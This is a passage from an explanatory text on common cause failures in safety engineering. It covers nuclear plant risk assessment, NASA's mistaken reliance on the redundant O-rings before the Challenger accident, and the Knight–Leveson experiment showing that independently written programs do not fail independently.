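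Precursors provide more evidence than core melts because there are many more of them. They also reveal combinations of failures that analysts might not have considered, although the probability of the remaining steps to a core melt still comes from a model. A precursor can look less dangerous than it was if the safeguards that worked share a cause of failure with those that did not.

### Common cause data and the alpha-factor model

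In the 1980s, nuclear analysts began to collect data on common cause failures from many plants and classify the failures by the number of parts affected. The alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu introduced in 1987, uses these counts directly. In a group of m similar parts, α_k is the fraction of failure events that affect exactly k of them.

Suppose that records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95, two failed in three, and all three failed in two. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If staff test all the pumps at the same time, the probability that a shared event disables a particular set of k pumps is

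Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q_t

Here Q_t is the total failure probability of one pump, C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 affected pumps from the remaining m − 1, and α_t is α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3, or 1.07. With Q_t at 10^-3, the results are:

- A particular pair fails together with a probability of 2.8 × 10^-5.
- All three fail together with a probability of 5.6 × 10^-5.
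- A shared event disables at least two pumps with a probability of 3 × 2.8 × 10^-5 + 5.6 × 10^-5, or 1.4 × 10^-4.

The same records contain 107 individual pump failures, 12 of them in shared events, so the beta factor is 11%. The basic beta-factor model, in which every shared event disables all three pumps, gives a probability of 1.1 × 10^-4 for losing all three, twice the alpha-factor result. It gives the same probability for losing at least two, which is too low. The choice between the models therefore matters most when a system needs two of its three parts to work or when an engineer is deciding whether to add a third.

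Analysts still need judgement to apply the formula. They must decide whether two pumps that failed a week apart count as one event, and whether a failure at a plant with four pumps could have happened at a plant with two. Even national databases contain few events in which every component in a large group failed.

### Safety goals and risk-informed regulation

Under safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death and no more than 0.1% to their risk of death from cancer. Harm to people is difficult to calculate for every decision, so the NRC also uses a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year as a benchmark.

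In 1988 the NRC asked all plant operators to look for severe-accident weaknesses at their own plants, and most responded with a PRA. The NRC also updated the 1975 study by analysing five plants. It had outside experts review the 1989 draft of the update because the review of the 1975 study had been weak.

Since 1998, the NRC has used numerical guidelines to judge proposed changes to a plant's equipment or procedures. It considers an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10^-6 per reactor-year very small. It may accept an increase of up to 10^-5 if the plant's total is below 10^-4. Whatever the calculated risk, the plant must also keep several layers of defence and adequate safety margins. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because the numbers are only one part of the decision.

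An increase of 10^-6 is far smaller than the uncertainty in a plant's total. Comparing the calculations before and after a change can still be useful, because errors common to both may cancel. They don't cancel if the change affects the part of the model that is in doubt. For example, if a plant operator proposes testing two redundant pumps less often and the model's beta factor is ten times too low, the calculated increase in risk from common cause failures will also be about ten times too low.

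By Ladkin's rule, the roughly 95 American reactors would have to run for more than 300 years without a core melt to confirm the 10^-4 benchmark with 95% confidence.

### Perrow's objection

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the Kemeny commission, challenged the approach in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding interactions. If Perrow is right, a PRA is likely to omit some of the most important accident sequences because nobody has thought of them.

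The accident partly fits this description. Operators in an emergency would find it hard to recognise a leak that makes the water level appear to rise, especially when a light indicates that the valve is closed. But the same interaction had occurred at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, so engineers could have put it in an event tree and warned operators. Perrow could reply that the next accident will involve a different interaction. His theory gives reasons to expect surprises but no way to estimate their frequency, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a plant's core damage frequency is 10^-3 or 10^-5.

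Defenders of PRA usually argue that it ranks weaknesses better than it estimates total risk. The Reactor Safety Study provides some support for this. Its analysts found that a problem with check valves, which stop water from flowing backwards, was the largest contributor to core melt risk in the pressurized-water reactor they studied. According to Lewis and colleagues, the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. The study's emphasis on small leaks and human error was also a better guide to Three Mile Island than regulators' attention to large pipe breaks.

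A ranking of accident causes can also be wrong because it omits some. The Reactor Safety Study had treated fire as negligible. The NRC's later five-plant study reanalysed Peach Bottom, one of the two plants analysed in 1975, and attributed about 2 × 10^-5 core melts per year to fire, more than four times the contribution from failures that started within the plant's own systems. External floods and accidents at several reactors on one site received much less attention.

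## The Challenger accident and the two O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. NASA had no comprehensive PRA of the Shuttle, and its managers relied on the second O-ring without a sound estimate of how likely the two were to fail together.

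### The joint

Morton Thiokol built each booster from four main steel segments filled with propellant. Workers stacked the segments at the launch site, which created three "field joints" per booster. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment fitted into a U-shaped channel in the lower one. The two O-rings ran around the booster in neighbouring grooves and filled the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty shielded the rings from the heat.

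At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty forward, compress the air between the putty and the first O-ring (the primary), and force that O-ring tightly into the gap. If gas got past the primary, the pressure was supposed to do the same to the secondary O-ring.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986), Thiokol first proposed two different kinds of seal, one on the side of the joint and one on its end face. The company expected this to give better redundancy because different manufacturing tolerances affected each seal and the two would respond differently during assembly. It later replaced the face seal with a second side seal, partly to make the rocket easier to assemble, and NASA agreed. The two O-rings in the final design were much more alike, and so more likely to share a weakness.

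### How one joint could disable both seals

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal parts bent away from each other and the gap at the O-rings widened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would close it. Engineers called this joint rotation, and it opened the gap at both O-rings at once. For the joint that failed on Challenger, the commission estimated that the gap grew by up to 0.029 inches at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary within 0.6 seconds of ignition.

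A compressed O-ring has to spring back quickly to keep touching metal that is moving away. Cold rubber does this slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of the joint:

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 100°F (38°C) | The O-ring stayed in contact. |
| 75°F (24°C) | It lost contact for 2.4 seconds. |
| 50°F (10°C) | It had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. |

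That August, Thiokol's Brian Russell told NASA that the secondary O-ring would seal in the first 0.17 seconds of ignition, was less likely to between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds, and had only a slight chance after that. The commission's tests also showed that putty could hold back the gas for half a second or more. By then the secondary was no longer a dependable backup, and the gap would be almost fully open at both O-rings.

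On the morning of the launch the air temperature was 36°F (2°C), and the commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint was at 28 ± 5°F (about −2°C). About seven inches of rain had fallen while the Shuttle stood on the pad. Any water in the joint would have frozen and might have pushed the secondary O-ring out of position. Cameras recorded smoke coming from the joint 0.7 seconds after ignition and a flame at 58 seconds.

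Even the test for redundancy may have made damage more likely. Workers checked the O-rings by pumping air into the space between them. They worried that putty might hide a leaking primary O-ring, so they raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later jet through them and strike the primary O-ring. Field joints showed O-ring anomalies on 14% of flights after checks at 50 pounds and on 56% after checks at 200 pounds. Temperature also varied between these flights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure.

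### From "redundant" to "single failure point"

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the joint soon after the 1977 test. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A memo he drafted in 1979 warned that the secondary O-ring could lose contact with its sealing surface completely. Thiokol doubted the measurements, and the two sides were still arguing about them when Challenger made its last flight.

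NASA kept a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could cause serious harm. In November 1980 it classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that total failure could destroy the vehicle but a backup existed. According to the entry, nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary O-ring might not work beyond that point. On 17 December they changed the classification to "Criticality 1" and described a leak past the primary O-ring as a "single failure point".

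NASA's rules required most Shuttle systems to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Part of the justification was that the Air Force's Titan III rocket had flown successfully with one O-ring per joint. But the Titan's insulation fitted together tightly and kept most of the gas pressure away from its O-ring, while the Shuttle had only putty in front of the seals.

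The new classification did little to change how people thought about the joint. Several managers told the commission that they still expected the secondary O-ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Documents at both organisations continued to list the joint as 1R. At a headquarters review in February 1985, more than two years after the change, officials heard that O-ring damage was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy".

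### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

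Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted failures of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Many occurred on the first few flights of a new design. Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket and thought special care might reduce this to just below 1 in 100. He doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the time. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure per flight was roughly double these figures.

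An early safety study estimated that about 1 in 40 launches of solid-fuel boosters would fail, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 on the basis of "engineering judgment". A later review for the Air Force criticised the earlier analysts for setting aside their own data, apparently on their sponsor's instructions, and concluded that the record suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then used 1 in 100,000 in its own safety analysis.

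NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply to a crewed vehicle, for which the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They reasonably noted that the boosters received more care than most rockets, but this could not justify lowering the failure estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that the experts who supplied the 1 in 100,000 figure for boosters had no formal analysis of the system to support it.

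A hypothetical example shows how redundancy could seem to justify such a number, though NASA did not calculate it this way. Suppose each of two seals fails on one flight in 316. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/316 squared, or about 1 in 100,000. With a beta factor of 10%, it is about 1 in 3,100. If every condition that defeats the first seal also defeats the second, it is 1 in 316.

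### What the temperature data showed

On the evening before the launch, engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center discussed the forecast of 31°F (−1°C) by telephone for about three hours. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joint at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past primary O-rings. Thiokol's engineers initially recommended waiting for warmer weather. But a flight at 75°F (24°C) in October 1985 had also damaged two O-rings, and a comparison of the flights with O-ring damage showed no clear trend with temperature. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

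The comparison left out the flights without damage. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged field-joint O-rings, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed these flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. If p is the chance that a given primary O-ring suffers damage and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is

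ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + bt

Each flight had six field joints and so six primary O-rings. The calculation finds the values of a and b that make the observed numbers of damaged O-rings most likely. With Simonoff's data, a is 5.085 and b is −0.1156. Fitting the same model to only the seven damaged flights almost eliminates the effect of temperature:

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage per O-ring, all 23 flights | Chance using only the 7 damaged flights |
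|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 22% |
| 53°F | 26% | 21% |
| 31°F | 82% | 21% |

At 31°F, the data from all flights predict damage to about five of the six primary O-rings, while the data from only the flights with damage predict damage to about one. The flights without damage were informative because they included almost all the warm ones. In *Challenger*, teaching notes that reprint the introduction to the 1989 paper, Cherry speculates that people might have noticed the trend even in the incomplete plot if the October 1985 flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two.

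Damage to a primary O-ring didn't usually cause a leak, so estimating the chance of an accident takes several more steps. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) illustrates them with data from before the accident:

| Step in one field joint at 31°F | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary | 0.95 | Extrapolation from warmer flights |
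| Gas gets past the eroded primary | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded O-rings |
| The secondary erodes too | 0.29 | 2 of 7 cases |
| The eroded secondary fails | Unknown | No failures before Challenger |

The first figure is higher than the 82% above because this model counts only erosion and also allows for the pressure of the leak check. If the last probability is 1 in 4, a given joint has a 2% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the six fails is 11%. If an eroded secondary O-ring always fails, the chance that at least one joint fails rises to 39%.

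Each probability in the table is conditional on the previous step because erosion and leakage were strongly related. In field joints, gas got past 29% of eroded primary O-rings but only 1.5% of uneroded ones.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is 13,000 times management's estimate for the whole Shuttle.

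The 13% is very uncertain. The launch temperature was 22 degrees below the coldest in the data, and the fitted curve may not keep its shape that far out. The National Research Council's 90% interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F runs from 0.5 to 1.0 per joint. If the secondary's unknown failure probability is fixed at 1 in 4, the interval for losing at least one joint runs from 1% to 12%, and uncertainty about that 1 in 4 would widen it. The result also depends heavily on a few flights. Leaving out the one at 53°F reduces the predicted chance of damage to each primary at 31°F from 82% to about 65%. But even the 1% at the bottom of the interval is 1,000 times management's figure, so the decision to launch did not depend on whether the best estimate was 5% or 15%.

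### How damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. After more erosion in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could never exceed 0.090 inches and found in laboratory tests that an O-ring with 0.095 inches removed still sealed. NASA and Thiokol treated this as a safety margin, and the flights continued.

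In April 1985 the primary O-ring in a joint near the nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, because it had never sealed. The secondary O-ring held but was also damaged. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the secondary held.

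The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, engineers and managers repeatedly saw the joint behave in ways its designers had not intended, analysed the damage and concluded that it was an acceptable risk. They then treated each safe return as evidence for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. They mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analyses, so Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the launch schedule.

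Feynman had criticised the same reasoning. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed in a test. He compared this to claiming a safety factor for a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The crack would show that the design had failed, even though the bridge was still standing. The erosion model was also weak, since some of the data behind it were twice as high as the fitted curve.

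One objection to Vaughan is that many people never accepted the damage. Ray had opposed the design since 1977, and Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, told colleagues in late 1985 that the company should stop shipping motors. Charles Perrow argued that explanations based on culture understate the role of power, and managers did overrule their engineers on the night before the launch. The commission also blamed individuals more than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to inform senior officials.

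In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing on every case of erosion and still recommended flying, which fits Vaughan's account of normalization better than it fits concealment. But they left out the effect of cold, and several senior officials said after the accident that nobody had told them about it. Normalization explains the years of continued flying better than it explains the evening before the launch, when the engineers who knew most about the seals advised against launching.

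Whichever explanation is right, NASA had treated near misses as evidence of safety. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation by Stan Kaplan, who used the Shuttle's near misses before the accident to update the estimated failure probability. He found a much higher risk than NASA's figures, just as the precursor studies did for nuclear reactors.

### NASA's return to probabilistic risk assessment

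NASA used numerical risk analysis early in the Apollo programme. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the analysts used pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem, which together gave a very low chance of success. Jones, in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019), adds that the analysis predicted many astronaut deaths and that people at NASA believed it. They stopped the analysis because it could have damaged the programme. The success of the Moon landings later made the predictions look foolish, but a handful of successful missions could not show that the risk was low.

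NASA relied instead on listing how each part could fail and how serious the result would be. This method works well for finding single parts that could destroy the vehicle, but it does not show which are likely to fail. After the accident, NASA and its contractors reviewed the whole Shuttle, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. Managers could not fix thousands of items at once, and without probabilities they had little basis for deciding which to fix first.

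The National Research Council recommended quantitative methods in 1988, but many at NASA still considered PRA expensive and too subjective. Several studies over the next few years helped to change this:

- One found that parts with a backup or a lower criticality rating could contribute up to 30% of the risk, so an analysis limited to single points of failure would miss a large share.
- Before launching the Galileo space probe, which carried plutonium, NASA had to commission an independent risk study. Its median estimate for a Shuttle failure was 1 in 78.
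- A study of the heat shield attributed 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to the black tiles on its underside. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could concentrate on those.
- In 1995 the first attempt at a comprehensive PRA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight.

The heat-shield study also identified a dependence between two systems that different NASA centres managed. Foam insulation from the external fuel tank could break off and hit the tiles. In 2003 a piece of this foam made a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry, killing another seven people. The study had identified the source of the debris more than a decade earlier, though it had not predicted the exact accident, since the foam hit a panel beside the tiles.

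NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. This is slightly worse than the 1995 range, though two accidents are too few to show that the range was wrong. The early models still did not handle dependence between failures well. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon reported that the software NASA was developing for its own Shuttle PRA did not yet treat common causes of failure properly.

When the shuttle programme ended, NASA analysts used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of the first flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 per flight, about 10,000 times management's old figure, and found that it had hardly fallen before Challenger because nobody had corrected the main causes. For the Artemis lunar programme, NASA sets limits in advance on the probability of losing the crew per mission.

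## Independently written software: the Knight–Leveson experiment and the limits of testing

The Shuttle's two O-rings gave little protection because the same conditions could defeat both. Two copies of a program usually give even less protection against a programming error, because both contain the error. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) described a possible remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without consulting one another, computers run all N versions on the same inputs, and a voter picks the majority answer.

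If three versions each fail on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3 × (10^-4)² of inputs, or three in 100 million. Supporters hoped these odds would let them spend less on developing and testing each version. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Another suggestion was to test two versions against each other and treat agreement as a sign that both were right, which would miss any mistake they had in common. Airbus was already using two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

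### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before the students began. They also told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

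Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results was wrong or the program crashed.

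Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, about half of all failures. On average, a program failed on 7 × 10^-4 of the inputs.

Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. If the programs' failure probabilities are p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

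and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates this comes to 1.27 × 10^-4, or 127 inputs in a million, but the actual number was 1,255.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
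| 4 | 242 | Less than 0.01 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | Almost none |
| **Total** | **1,255** | **127** |

If the programs had failed independently, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 127) across sets of a million tests. The observed total was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

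Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in the whole experiment, so independence would predict 0.3 joint failures for this pair.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The programs had to check, for example, whether three points lay on a straight line. Several students calculated the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if the points are in line, but more than one forgot the second case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

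Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on these points. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and routine tests catch most individual slips, so the faults that remain are mainly common misconceptions.

### The critics and the reply

The programmers were students, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would apply to other software, but they advised against using N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, published a series of objections. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

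The critics said the students had worked too casually for the experiment to count as N-version programming, and a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were much more reliable than those in the one UCLA experiment with published failure rates for individual programs. The UCLA programs had failed on 27% of inputs, though those inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

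The critics also cited a newer UCLA study, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little freedom to write different programs.

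Joseph argued that a voting system fails only if most versions give the *same* wrong answer, since otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson counted any case in which a majority of versions failed, because a program that produces no answer has also failed. The better definition depends on the system. A railway can turn its signals red when its programs disagree, but a flight-control system has to keep working.

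A NASA experiment did more to settle the matter than these arguments did. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a process much like the one the critics recommended. The researchers, who included Kelly, also found that the programs did not fail independently. Nobody had shown that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but neither experiment could establish how common such failures would be in professional software.

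### Why separate teams are not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact. Its model assumes only that some inputs are more difficult than others.

Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, defined as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. For one particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

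P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities, which is the estimate an engineer would get by assuming independence. The second term cannot be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, so assuming independence understates the average risk of a joint failure whenever difficulty varies.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each causes one program in ten to fail, while the rest never cause a failure. A randomly chosen program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail would be 10^-6, but it is actually 0.01 × 0.1², or 10^-4. If the first program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. This is equivalent to a beta factor of about 10%.

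With the counts from the Knight–Leveson experiment, the square of the mean in the formula is 4.9 × 10^-7 and the variance is about 1.25 × 10^-5, so two programs chosen at random fail together on roughly 1.3 × 10^-5 of inputs. That is 26 times the rate expected if they failed independently, but it corresponds to a beta factor of just under 2%, much lower than the 12% that the Norwegian researchers found for shutdown valves.

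Adding versions improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent. In a hypothetical example by Eckhardt and Lee, the average program failed on 2 × 10^-4 of inputs. With independent failures, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below 10^-9. When they allowed some inputs to be harder than others, it took 17 versions. Adding versions can even make a system less reliable. If 60% of programmers would write a program that fails on a certain input, a larger set of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority on that input.

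### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, if each method had its own 1% of hard inputs and the two groups did not overlap, the programs would never fail together. If half of each method's hard inputs were also hard for the other, the joint failure probability would be 5 × 10^-5.

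In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment. In their model, using different methods is still better for a system in which either of two programs can do the job, provided both methods produce equally reliable programs. The benefit could disappear if the second method produces much less reliable programs. With two-out-of-three voting, mixing methods can do worse than using one method throughout.

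Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same reasoning applies to hardware, with operating conditions taking the place of inputs. If hot weather makes every pump more likely to fail, two pumps will fail together more often than the product of their average failure probabilities, even if no single event disables both.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether separately written versions are worthwhile. Airbus used them in the A320, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on them. Boeing did not use them in the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted discussion between software engineers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. Boeing considered that discussion an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which all the teams would have followed.

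### What testing can and cannot establish

Showing by testing that a program fails no more than 10^-9 times per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence. If several versions of the program failed independently, testing each one separately and multiplying their failure probabilities would be far quicker. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail on the same run about 10^-8 times per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10^-2 per hour.

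To narrow this range, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together. In a system that meets the 10^-9 target, joint failures must be rarer than 10^-9 per hour, so measuring them takes as long as testing the complete system. An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but cannot establish it for extremely reliable ones.

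Engineers can also record how a program's failure rate falls as they remove faults, then extrapolate to estimate its current rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs, with a target of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The most favourable of the six would need 45,000 years.

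The wait is so long because testers usually find the most troublesome faults first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault causes errors at a rate of 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour, which would be 23 times the aviation limit if those errors were catastrophic.

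Testing can demonstrate less ambitious targets, particularly for systems that act only on demand. A run of 4,600 simulated demands without a failure shows with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10^-3, and 46,000 demands show that it is below 10^-4. Littlewood and colleagues report that the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor completed a test of this kind. Faster computers have since made long simulations easier to run. But the result depends on the quality of the simulator and of the method for deciding which answers are correct, and extra test runs do little to remove doubts about either.

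### Diversity still prevents many failures

Extra versions can still improve reliability when their failures are not independent. Knight and Leveson calculated an average failure rate of about 4 × 10^-5 for three-version systems built from their 27 programs, compared with 7 × 10^-4 for a single program. Voting therefore made the average system nearly 20 times more reliable, but if failures had been independent, it would have been more than 600 times more reliable.

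However, a buyer gets one particular system, which may be less reliable than the average. Some three-version systems were less reliable than some single programs, and voting could not have improved on the six programs that never failed. In another experiment, professional programmers wrote a main program and a backup that took over when a check detected an error. The backup prevented about 70% of the failures.

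Even identical copies of a program can help if they run slightly out of step, because many software failures depend on an unusual combination of events inside the computer that may not occur on a second machine. Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in this way, survived 82% of their software failures. Assuming that identical programs always fail together is therefore too pessimistic for such faults, though it is reasonable for a wrong formula.

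The practical objection to writing a second version has been cost, since the money could instead pay for better testing of the first. Littlewood and colleagues found too little published data to say which is the better use of the money. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions, though different models can also make the same mistakes.

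### A second channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. Channel A is a full-featured program with a measurable probability of failure on demand. Channel B does one simple safety task and is small enough that its developers can try to prove it correct. Instead of estimating B's failure rate, they estimate the probability that it contains any fault at all. Then

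P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Two programs tend to fail together because a difficult input affects both. But whether B contains a fault is settled before any input arrives, so it doesn't depend on how difficult the input is. The formula multiplies A's probability of failure by the probability that B is imperfect, and assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

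The two estimates can themselves be dependent. Suppose that B's 1% chance of imperfection comes entirely from the possibility that both specifications contain the same wrong requirement, and that A would then fail on one demand in 20. This alone contributes up to 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 × 10^-4, to the probability that both fail, which is 50 times the figure obtained by multiplying the two estimates. A's average failure probability could still be one in 1,000, so the separate estimates would not reveal the problem. The argument works best when B is simple and its requirements were derived separately from A's.

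An assessor can also combine a belief that a program is perfect with evidence from testing. Suppose the assessor gives a program a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault, and it then runs for t hours without failing. A frequent fault would probably have appeared by then, and a very rare one adds little risk. The worst case is a fault with a rate of about 1/t, and even then the program's expected failure rate is only about 0.04/t. For 10^-9 per hour, this takes 40 million failure-free hours instead of three billion. (The comparison is rough, because one figure limits an average and the other is a 95% confidence bound.)

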